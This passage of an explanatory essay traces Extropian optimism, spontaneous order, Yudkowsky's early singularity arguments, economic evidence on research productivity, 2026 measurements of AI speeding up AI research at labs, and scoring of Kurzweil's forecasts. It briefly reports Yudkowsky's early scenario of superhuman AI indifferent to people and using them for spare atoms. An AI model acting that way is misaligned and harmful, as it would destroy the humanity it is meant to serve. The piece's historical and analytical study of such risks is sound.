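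The original defined dynamic optimism as a positive, empowering and rational attitude to what individuals and groups can achieve, judging by the Czech translation, *Dynamický optimismus* (More, 1998). More was trying to separate it from religious faith. He argued that believers trust God, the state or visitors from space to make things better, and so have no reason to do anything. He called this optimism passive, and in the 1996 commentary he compared it to that of Dr Pangloss, Voltaire's character who insists that all is for the best.

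He rewrote the essay for a wider public in the later 1990s. In the new version he recalls that the students around him at Oxford protested against one thing after another, and that he decided protest had become their approach to life. But he also thought that people who assumed all would be well were not helping themselves. He listed twelve habits of the dynamic optimist. Five are ways of interpreting events, such as dwelling on opportunities and not complaining, and seven are ways of influencing them, such as experimenting and taking responsibility.

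Near the start, More distinguished optimism from the belief that life will get better. He wrote that the belief is purely factual, and either right or wrong, while optimism is a set of "personal commitments to certain modes of thinking and behaving". This distinction is important for understanding what the Extropians expected.

Some list members found this less new than More did. Brodsky (1996) compared it to Dale Carnegie, the author of *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, and to est, a self-improvement course of the 1970s. Others disliked the name, and the novelist Damien Broderick recommended "critical optimism", as More reminded him in July 1997. More eventually chose "practical optimism". In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, he hoped the phrase would suggest an active and critical attitude instead of a mindless one. Walker was dismayed to find it in the revised principles and replied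 that practical optimism "is not going to get us into space".

### Why nobody was supposed to be in charge

An individual's attitude can't make a whole civilization's technology turn out well, so the Extropians relied on spontaneous order for that, an idea they took mainly from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A spontaneous order is a pattern, such as a language or a market, that nobody designed and that comes from many people following a few rules.

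More (1991), in *Order Without Orderers*, argued that markets would steer the new technologies better than governments, mainly because planners can't get the knowledge they need. A planner would need to know what billions of people want and can do, but much of that knowledge is practical skill that its owners can't put into words. Official statistics are also wrong when they first appear and out of date by the time anyone corrects them. Prices avoid the problem because a producer who finds a better method can charge less without explaining the method to anybody.

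More extended this to human enhancement. He thought that people who were free to experiment on themselves would try many paths and discover things no committee would have thought of, and that trade would spread the discoveries. He therefore wanted to abolish the US Food and Drug Administration and the rules on genetic and chemical self-modification. Parents would choose their children's genes without the state's involvement. Groups that wanted to live differently could eventually move to space habitats.

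More also had a reason to expect people to behave better. In computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray one another. The best performer was a simple strategy called Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating, punishes a betrayal once and then forgives. This works only if the players expect to meet again, so he reasoned that people who lived for centuries, with their records available on computer networks, would have much less to gain from fraud or war.

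The same essay applied the idea to computers. Drexler and the programmer Mark Miller had proposed "agoric" systems, in which programs would own their data and bid against each other for memory and processing time. More believed that such markets could coordinate the parts of an artificial mind. He also predicted correctly, and earlier than most people, that neural networks would do better than AI built from explicit rules. His reason was that a network organizes itself.

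The argument about knowledge is good when people can try something, see the result and stop, but it is much weaker for the dangers Drexler had described. More's market depends on property rights, and he expected anyone who violated them to pay restitution. Restitution requires a surviving victim and a culprit with enough money, and a replicator that consumed the biosphere would leave neither. Tit for Tat has a similar limit, because it restrains players who can hurt each other later, but a country able to disarm its rivals overnight, or a machine far stronger than everyone around it, need not fear retaliation.

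More's other main example of spontaneous order was biological evolution, which produced eyes and brains without a designer but also drove most of the species that ever lived to extinction. Such an order can be very productive without being good for those living in it, and More himself stressed that a market has no goal.

### Whether an attitude can be a forecast

More clearly distinguished optimism from prediction, but he did not keep to the distinction. In the rewritten essay he claimed that the nature of the world normally makes optimism realistic. In the 1996 commentary he predicted powerful remedies for many ancient ills, "requiring only that we take charge and create that future". Both are factual claims, and the fact that optimism is a helpful attitude is not evidence for them.

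His evidence that optimism works came mostly from the psychologist Martin Seligman, who had tested newly hired insurance salesmen. Those who explained events optimistically outsold the pessimists by 8% in their first year and 31% in their second. A group who had failed the company's usual test, but scored high on optimism, outsold the pessimists by 57% in the second year. A salesman who expects to succeed makes another call after a refusal, so his expectation helps to bring about the sale, but expecting a superhuman machine to be kind would not make it kind.

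Where effort does affect the outcome, hope can change the odds, but the forecast should then reflect the new odds. Suppose a research project has a 10% chance of finding a cure worth fifty times the project's cost. The project is well worth funding. A hopeful team might work harder and raise the chance to 15%, but the project will still probably fail, and anyone planning around the cure ought to know that.

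The Extropians argued for cryonics without predicting that it would work. Ralph Merkle's version of the argument compares four cases, depending on whether you sign up and whether cryonics works. You live only if you sign up and it works. David Krieger, who explained this argument in the FAQ, thought the chance of revival was small but worth the money.

They also had a method for keeping hopes and forecasts apart. The issue of *Extropy* that carried "Dynamic Optimism" also carried Robin Hanson's proposal for "idea futures", a market in which people would bet on scientific and technical questions, such as when nanotechnology would arrive. Enthusiasts who bet according to their hopes would lose money to more careful bettors. In his 1991 essay, More had praised the plan because it was itself a spontaneous order.

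When members wanted a date, they usually extrapolated from computer hardware, as Moravec had. An answer in the FAQ estimated that the brain had about 50,000 times the computing power of the hundred PCs that one could buy in 1998 for the cost of hiring an engineer. If computing power doubled every two years, computers would close that gap in about 32 years, or by 2030, and the most common guess for the near edge of the Singularity was 2035. Contributors to *Extropy* had published their own estimated dates in 1995. Optimism may have made such figures more welcome, but the calculation does not depend on it. The claim that the outcome would be good had no comparable calculation to support it and depended much more on optimism.

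It was also least suited to that claim. Concentrating on what might work helps people build something, but to find out whether it is safe they have to look for what might go wrong. More did say that a dynamic optimist should notice warning signs. But he advised attending to the downsides of life only as far as this helps one move ahead, which is poor advice for a safety inspector, who may have to halt the work.

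### Doubts inside the movement

Hughes found that members occasionally discussed on the list how new technologies might end in catastrophe, but he wrote that others generally dismissed the dangers as either easy to fix or acceptable given the rewards. In September 1997 one subscriber wrote that she was an Extropian "to the core" but was falling behind, and that with everything accelerating, things could only get worse for her. Fabulich (1997), in *Help! Leisure or Extro-Holocaust?*, replied by posting the whole of More's rewritten essay, which he said was what made extropy great for him. The essay might well encourage a discouraged person, but it doesn't address whether she was right that acceleration would leave some people behind.

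When the critic Mark Dery asked Moravec, who sat on the institute's board, about the social effects of robots, Moravec answered that these were largely irrelevant because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", as Hughes quotes him. The Principles describe a more comforting prospect, in which people merge with their machines and gain freedom by doing so.

More did call for "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" in his 1996 commentary. The next year Drexler titled his keynote "How to be Cautious and Conservative". By 2001 the institute was acknowledging that AI and nanotechnology had dangers as well as enormous potential for good. But it devoted much more of its introduction to that year's conference to people who wanted to stop these technologies, including Bill Joy. It described the conference as part of a "cultural counter-offensive".

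The disagreement was sometimes sharper in private argument. Yudkowsky reported in *The Singularitarian Principles* that he had seen some people argue that nanotechnology was the key to the future and that a superhuman AI would inevitably exterminate humanity. He believed nearly the opposite, that nanotechnology was the threat and AI the best hope of surviving it.

### Yudkowsky's four years

Yudkowsky was a teenager when he wrote *Staring into the Singularity* in 1996. He began with the observation that computing speed doubles every two years, then asked what would happen once computers did the research that produces the doubling. Suppose machines reach human level and take two years to double their own speed. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

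2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 ÷ (1 − ½) = 4 years

As in Moravec's runaway equations, growth becomes infinite on a definite date, here after four years. Most of the change comes at the end. The machines are about a thousand times faster than at the start after ten doublings, with a day and a half left, and a million times faster after twenty, with two minutes left.

Since nothing physical can become infinite, the series must break down somewhere, and the useful question is how early. The four-year total depends on each doubling taking the same amount of work as the last. If each doubling took 50% more work, every step would last three-quarters as long as the one before, and the total would be eight years. If each took twice as much work, every step would last two years, and faster machines would only maintain the old pace.

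It also assumes that thinking is the only thing that takes time. Suppose building and testing chips takes three months of each two-year step, and faster thought can't shorten that. Ten doublings then take six years. After that, doublings come about every three months, which is still very fast but never becomes infinite. Finally, it took a whole industry, with its laboratories and factories, to achieve the two-year doubling, so one machine as clever as one engineer would not be enough to start the series.

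### The Singularity as a project

In 2000 Yudkowsky turned the expectation into a programme of action. His *Singularitarian Principles* gave a new definition of a Singularitarian that required activism. He graded helping when an opportunity arises as 25%, looking for opportunities as 50%, and planning and creating them as 80%. Another principle required a Singularitarian to want the Singularity for everyone, which excluded anyone who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind.

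More and Yudkowsky were both optimists, but More wanted people to improve their own lives and let the market combine their efforts, while Yudkowsky wanted them to concentrate on one event, the creation of superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky kept the Extropian dislike of authority, and wrote that a programmer working for a Singularitarian project should not think of herself as an employee, since she was using her funder's money to pursue her own goal. But he rejected the idea that the technologies would help each other produce a good outcome. He believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a very short global war, so researchers had to create superhuman intelligence first.

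He gave two main reasons for hurrying. The first was that somebody would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and "at least intelligence can have conscience". The second was that 150,000 people were dying every day, and an earlier Singularity might save many of them. He still opposed bans on nanotechnology, partly because he thought others would develop it instead, as Vinge thought about automation, and partly because he thought a ban would encourage legislators to regulate AI next.

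The first reason shows only that a superintelligence could be good, not that it would be. Yudkowsky accepted this. He said the most common bad scenario was probably one in which superhuman minds have no particular reason to be fond of people and use them for spare atoms. He had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be super-ethical. He still thought so in the 2001 revision, but he no longer assumed that its ethics would look like kindness. He would not have ruled out the project even if extinction were certain, because he thought dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age.

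At 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would lose about 55 million lives, provided that the Singularity would have ended death. About six billion people were alive in 2000, so if an extra year of work on safety reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 60 million lives on average, slightly more than the delay would lose. Yudkowsky's case for speed therefore depends on his belief that delay would not change humanity's basic options. Anyone who thinks that more time would make the machines even slightly safer should reach the opposite conclusion, as Yudkowsky later did.

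## Whether technological progress speeds up in the way they assumed

Kurzweil, Vinge and the young Yudkowsky all assumed that technology helps to produce better technology, so that progress feeds on itself. Critics have replied since at least 2000 that discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out. A formula from economics helps to locate the disagreement:

rate of progress = number of researchers × output per researcher

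Progress here means percentage growth, such as chip density doubling every two years. If keeping up that pace takes 1,000 researchers now and 2,000 a decade later, output per researcher has halved. Kurzweil expected both output per researcher and the number of researchers to rise, because better tools make researchers more productive and success attracts money to hire more of them. Most of his critics say output per researcher falls. Good and Vinge relied more on the number of researchers. Once machines did the research, that number could grow as fast as people could build computers.

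Both sides can be partly right, because progress can speed up even as research gets harder. In Yudkowsky's series of doublings, machines that do all the research keep speeding up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. The disagreement therefore depends on how much harder each advance makes the next one.

### Lists of milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted milestones in the history of life and technology from fifteen different lists, and found that the gaps between them shrink steadily towards the present. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting and was one of Kurzweil's sources, drew the opposite conclusion. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he argued that such growth follows an S-curve, in which a quantity N grows at the rate rN(1 − N/K) and levels off at a ceiling K. Early on, an S-curve looks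 almost exactly like an exponential, because N grows at 99% of its full exponential rate when it is 1% of the ceiling, and at 90% when it is 10% of the ceiling. Modis thought that the pace of change was close to its peak around the end of the twentieth century and would then decline.

Kurzweil agreed that single technologies follow S-curves, but he expected a new technology to take over each time one levelled off. Past data can't settle whether he was right, because the early part of a curve contains very little information about where its ceiling is. Modis had the same problem, since he had to estimate the ceiling to know that the peak was near.

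Modis also objected that people had selected the milestones. People looking back remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Suppose a compiler names one event from ten billion years ago, one from a billion, one from a hundred million, and so on down to ten years. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so the events form a straight line on Kurzweil's kind of chart whatever the real pace of history was. Kurzweil answered that fifteen lists by different people gave the same pattern. This clears him of picking events to suit his theory, but all the compilers were looking back from roughly the same date, so their lists could share the same bias.

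Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Navy's research centre in China Lake, used a much longer list in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), with about 7,200 innovations from a reference history of science and technology. He divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, roughly the same as in 1600.

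Kurzweil's criticism that the list is arbitrary is fair, but it applies equally to his own milestones. Historians may also need more time to recognize which recent inventions matter. Huebner's count also measures only output per person. The world had about half a billion people in 1600 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so at the same rate per person, his figures imply about four innovations a year in 1600 and 45 in 2005.

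### The brain and the software

Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who funded a large brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that computers would keep getting faster. But they thought human-level software would require a deep understanding of how the brain produces thought, and that a "complexity brake" would slow progress towards it. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they find more special cases and need more elaborate theories. Output per researcher would therefore fall at the point where Kurzweil's forecast required it to rise.

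Kurzweil answered the same month, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*, that the brain is much more repetitive than Allen supposed. He repeated his argument that the genome is too small to hold a complicated design. He also said that the outer layer of the brain repeats one basic pattern of cells hundreds of millions of times, so scientists would have to understand the pattern rather than every copy of it.

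Neuroscientists have not settled whether Allen and Greaves were right about the brain. The question matters less for AI than either side of the debate expected, because engineers built today's models without first working out how the brain thinks. Allen and Greaves may have described brain science correctly and still been wrong about how long AI would take.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had already attacked the assumption that software keeps up with hardware. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he wrote that programs seem to follow a reverse Moore's law, getting slower and more bloated as processors get faster. Programmers still could not make large systems reliable, and he saw no reason to think faster processors would help.

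Kurzweil pointed to his own industry, speech recognition, where a program cost $5,000 and recognized 1,000 words in 1985, while one in 2000 cost $50 and recognized 100,000. The product improved enormously, but the comparison doesn't show why, since the later program also ran on a much faster computer. He gave a better example in his later reply to Allen. The mathematician Martin Grötschel had estimated that a certain production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, an improvement of 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

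That was one favourable case, but Hernandez and Brown (2020), two researchers at OpenAI, later made a similar measurement in AI itself. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, they found that training a network to recognize photographs as well as AlexNet, a leading system of 2012, took 44 times less calculation by 2019. Moore's law would have made the same calculation only 11 times cheaper over those seven years. Lanier's complaint may still be true of office software, but in this part of AI the methods had improved faster than the chips.

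### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured both terms of the formula in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). To estimate the number of researchers, they divided research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which removes the effect of rising salaries.

Moore's law was one of their main cases. From 1971 to 2014, chip density grew by about 35% a year, doubling every two years, while the effective number of researchers working on it rose 18-fold. Since the pace of growth stayed the same, output per researcher must have fallen to an eighteenth of its starting level, a decline of nearly 7% a year. The trend that Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil extended into the future was real, but companies sustained it by hiring more and more people.

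They found the same pattern in crop yields, new drugs and the accounts of individual firms. In the United States as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity grew no faster. They concluded that the country must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

Kurzweil could reply that percentages understate what better tools achieve. Density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so a doubling at the end of that period added about two million times as many components to a given area of silicon as one at the start. Even after dividing by 18 to account for the growth in the number of researchers, each researcher was adding over 100,000 times as many as in 1971. But his forecasts depend on continued exponential growth, for which the percentage is the right measure. He also counted the growing investment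 as part of his law, so the result damages his explanation of the curve more than the curve itself.

The study's figures for chips can be read as consistent with a singularity, although it is usually cited against the idea. An 18-fold increase over 21 or 22 doublings means that each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before, far less than the twofold increase that would prevent a runaway. At that rate, Yudkowsky's four-year runaway would take only about eight months longer. Chip research did not run away in this way because people did it, and faster chips do not create more people to do research.

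For the whole economy, by contrast, the study's estimate implies that each doubling of productivity takes eight or nine times as much research as the last. Even if machines did all the research, and each doubling of productivity doubled the amount they could do, progress would slow down. Whether AI research can accelerate itself depends on which of these two cases it resembles more.

### Nordhaus looks for a singularity in the accounts

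The economist William Nordhaus asked what a singularity would look like in economic statistics. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, describes two ways that fast progress in computing could make the growth of a whole economy keep accelerating.

Whether rapid progress in some industries speeds up overall growth depends on what people buy. If 5% of the economy improves by 30% a year and the rest by 1%, overall growth is about 2.5%. If people respond to falling prices by spending more of their income on the fast-improving goods, until these make up half of the economy, growth rises to 15.5%. But if they spend the savings on haircuts, housing and medical care, the fast-improving goods' share of spending shrinks and overall growth falls. Nordhaus found that industries with rapidly falling prices had not generally taken a larger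 share of spending.

Growth could also speed up because of how goods are made. If computers and robots can easily replace workers, businesses will keep adding machines as they get cheaper, and output will no longer depend on the number of workers. In that case, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital (machines, buildings and software) should be receiving a rising share of income, and information technology should be making up a growing part of that capital.

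Nordhaus ran seven tests, and five came out negative. The most direct test was whether productivity growth was accelerating, and it was not. In the United States, productivity growth rose for about a decade after 1995, as computers and the internet spread through business, and then fell back. The two positive tests were the rising share of income going to capital and the rising share of information technology within capital. Even these shares were growing so slowly that he estimated they would not cross the threshold for about a century.

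His data mostly cover the period before modern AI, when computers still needed people for most tasks. They are good evidence against Kurzweil's claim that progress in general was already accelerating rapidly around 2000, but weaker evidence about what happens once machines do the research, as Good and Vinge had in mind.

The AI industry itself now meets Nordhaus's first condition. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 it has fallen about 13-fold a year, faster than the price of electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. If customers had merely bought the same amount of AI more cheaply, the industry's revenue would have collapsed. Instead the revenue of the leading companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold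 in 2025, and in the early part of 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

Part of that apparent acceleration comes from averaging. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic made up more of the total, even without either company speeding up. The industry is also a small part of the world economy, and Nordhaus's test concerns the whole economy. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) still describe American output per person as having grown roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and the computer all arrived in that time without permanently raising the rate.

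### Where AI's recent gains came from

If AI improved only because companies bought more chips, progress would stop speeding up when the money ran out. Better methods matter more to this question, because an AI that can do research could in principle find them without waiting for new factories.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests to place every model on one scale of capability. They then assumed a simple relation:

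C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, and b is the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The number of operations needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

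The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year in total, and better methods alone would have provided about 0.3. But the three families of Meta models gave very different values of k, so the improvement estimated as sixfold could be anywhere from none to fiftyfold.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, though a reply on backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, suggested that the largest ones had probably used more. By comparison, Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps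 the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to try out their ideas.

Smaller experiments give a slower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below sixfold. Both results may be right, because Patel and Han used only small models and left out the later stages of training, where companies have made large gains. Still, most of the improvement they found came from collecting and filtering better text, which is a less obvious example of progress speeding itself up than a machine redesigning its successor.

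Vinge's half-serious "Murphy's Counterpoint" held that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. The formula used by Ho and colleagues supports or contradicts this, depending on how capability is measured. On their scale, capability does grow with the logarithm of computing. But they also matched the scale to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. By that measure, ability grows roughly as the 0.62 power of computing, so ten times as much computing lets a model handle tasks about four times as long.

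No measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way that temperature does, where a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming wherever it starts. A change in a model's score may therefore reflect a real acceleration or just a property of the test. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this problem affects every claim about the speed of AI progress.

### AI as a researcher

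Until recently, the main point of disagreement concerned a hypothetical machine. AI now does a substantial part of the work at the companies that build it, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 to find out how much difference this makes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that after October 2025 the company's models improved at about 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

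Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Researchers' productivity must have risen by more than that, because experiments also need computers, and AI does not make those more plentiful. In July 2026 a researcher writing for METR (2026) guessed that people would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a more cautious guess, that people working four times as fast would make progress 1.75 times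 as fast. Interpolating from these two guesses suggests that AI would have to make researchers between 2.7 and 3.8 times as productive to explain METR's result.

Direct estimates of productivity are lower. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), participants typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff, who knew that people tend to overestimate this effect, gave the lowest answers. When Anthropic's Mythos model was new, the Redwood author's best guess was that AI had sped up the company's work by a factor of about 1.55. Either the models of the following months helped much more, or something else caused part of the acceleration.

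The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), suggests that reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems at length before answering, may explain the recent acceleration in AI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI was not yet good enough to do much research. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount a year later. Each company's rate of improvement rose once and then held steady, so Anthropic may have benefited later from the same invention. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributes the acceleration it found, on three of four measures, to reasoning models.

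This explanation fits the 2025 change well, and METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to it. It fits OpenAI's figures for 2026 less well. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a company can measure it before the later stage of training that makes a model good at reasoning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined this measure for 13 OpenAI models. Its logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Reasoning training can't directly explain this acceleration, but larger training runs or better data could. The new trend also covers less than a year of results on text taken from OpenAI's own code.

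The public also has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible.

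### Waiting for the experiment

Max More told Vinge in 1998 that even a very fast mind would have to wait for experiments, and scientists who use AI now report something similar. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 of them in Britain and the United States for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, this is like having 18% more time. But about 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Hypotheses had become easier to come up with, but laboratory testing and checking the AI's results had not kept up.

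If 40% of a project's time goes into experiments that faster thinking can't shorten, then even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. Going further would require speeding up the experiments too, with laboratory robots or with simulations good enough to replace some of them. Moravec's robots would then be needed for rapid progress in biology and chemistry, as well as being one of its results.

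Nonetheless, 98% of respondents to a survey by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents were academics who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were likely to think well of it. On average, reading and writing made up more than half of each scientist's use of ChatGPT in the study, and these uses don't shorten experiments. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies checking the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the most urgent problem for science funders.

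Slow physical experiments hold back AI research less than most fields, because its experiments run on computers. A company can test a new training method in days, while a drug trial takes years. If progress begins to speed up further progress, this should therefore happen first in AI, and other technologies may follow only as fast as people can build and test them. Machine intelligence would then change rapidly, as Vinge expected, without the simultaneous revolution in everything else that Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress implies.

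### The figures that would decide it

To tell whether AI research resembles chip research or the whole economy, an outsider would need two series of figures from inside a company: how much research effort it puts in each year, and how much more efficient its methods become. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, which is about 2.6 doublings, and the company had to double its research effort each year to keep up that pace, each doubling of efficiency would take about 31% more effort than the last. The yearly doubling of effort is an invented figure.

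That is well below the dividing line of two. The line is lower, though, if AI can supply the labour but not the computers. With computers fixed, doubling the labour speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.47 on the METR researcher's guess and 1.32 on Redwood's. A 31% increase in difficulty would leave room for acceleration in the first case and almost none in the second. A modest difference in how much research depends on computers is therefore enough to determine whether the result is an intelligence explosion or steady growth.

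Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some methods help large models much more than small ones, so part of the measured improvement in methods may depend on having more computers each year. Davidson thinks the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would show whether it is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes a start by reporting how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides up its computing power.

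The strongest evidence of acceleration would be a pace of improvement that keeps rising for several years while staff and computing power stay roughly level. If Anthropic's rate of improvement rises from twice its old value to three and then four times, reasoning models will not explain the increase. If it settles at twice the old value, as OpenAI's did after 2024, the company has made one large advance and then returned to ordinary progress. A single year's data can easily mislead. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time.

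## How the dated forecasts turned out

By the end of 2026, most of the forecast dates have passed or are only a few years off. Kurzweil made more dated forecasts than anyone else. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and 2029 in hundreds of short statements, and several people have checked the first two sets. Kurzweil has rated his own accuracy as high as 94%, while his harshest scorer has given him 7%.

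### What counts as a prediction

A book's score depends on how the scorer divides its text into separate predictions. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. This is wrong if counted as one prediction but half right if counted as two, because local roads were conventional in 2009, as they had been in 1999.

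Vague words cause as much trouble in scoring. The claim that people "commonly" wear computers in their clothing is true if a few million people do, but false if a reader in 1999 would have taken "commonly" to mean most people. Predictions can also depend on the same product. If four of them require glasses that project images into the eye, the absence of those glasses counts as four errors unless the scorer groups them as one.

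Easy predictions also raise a score. Dan Luu, a software engineer who compared the records of well-known futurists, gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Caplan scored so well because he mostly bets against other people's rash claims and makes very cautious ones himself. His score is good evidence that he is careful, but it doesn't make him the best guide to new technology. Someone who predicts every year that little will change is usually right but misses the most important changes.

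A fairer test would compare each forecast with what informed people expected at the time. Nobody has done this for Kurzweil's books, partly because it is hard to judge afterwards how obvious a forecast looked in 1999.

### The world of 2009

The most careful scoring of the forecasts for 2009 came from Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) first judged ten predictions chosen at random. He thought five were at least partly true and four at least partly false, and he could not classify the other. He then asked for volunteers. Eighteen people offered and nine took part, according to his *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*. They made 531 judgements on 172 statements, using a scale from true to false with "cannot decide" in the middle.

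Two of the rules favoured Kurzweil. The volunteers gave his predictions until 2011 to come true, and they didn't mark a statement down for being obvious. But a prediction had to be clear enough in 1999 for someone who believed it to profit from it, and the volunteers gave ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt.

The nine volunteers rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide about the rest. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website called Youtopia, rated 30% true and 57% false. Its members chose which statements to judge, but together they covered all but one, so their choice of statements can't explain the difference. Unlike the first group, they were not told to judge each statement separately from its neighbours, so someone who had just marked one sentence of a paragraph false may have been more likely to mark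 the next one false.

Kurzweil counted differently, saying early in 2010 that the book contained 108 predictions for 2009. He rated 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) had found 147 predictions in the same book, and he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and three wrong. The share he rated entirely or essentially correct fell from 94% to 86%, mainly because he had divided the predictions more finely, which produced many more partial successes.

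Kurzweil's reasons explain most of the gap. One prediction was that computer databases would hold lifetime patient records. He marked it correct because it "does not say that this is common or ubiquitous", and cited a 2008 survey in which 38% of American doctors with office practices used at least a partial electronic records system. Armstrong's volunteers had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood the prediction to mean, and most readers would have imagined a system that covered most patients.

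Kurzweil also defended the claim that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, checked this claim in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). He cited a market survey's forecast that such chips would have about 6% of the non-memory market by 2015, five years after Kurzweil had called them common.

Kurzweil fairly complained that critics had picked out seven or eight failures from more than a hundred predictions and ignored the successes. He was also right that a smartphone is a personal computer. But a forecast can be read so generously that it was already true when it was made. In a 2005 talk, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be so small. Rennie pointed out that if the spread of smartphones and music players makes this true, it was already true during the talk, since people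 in the audience probably had such devices in their pockets.

The category "essentially correct" is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's own reason for making forecasts. He began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, as he repeats in the same 2010 essay. He counts his predictions that speech translation and self-driving cars would be common by 2009 as essentially correct, but an entrepreneur whose product relied on either one could have gone bankrupt waiting for it.

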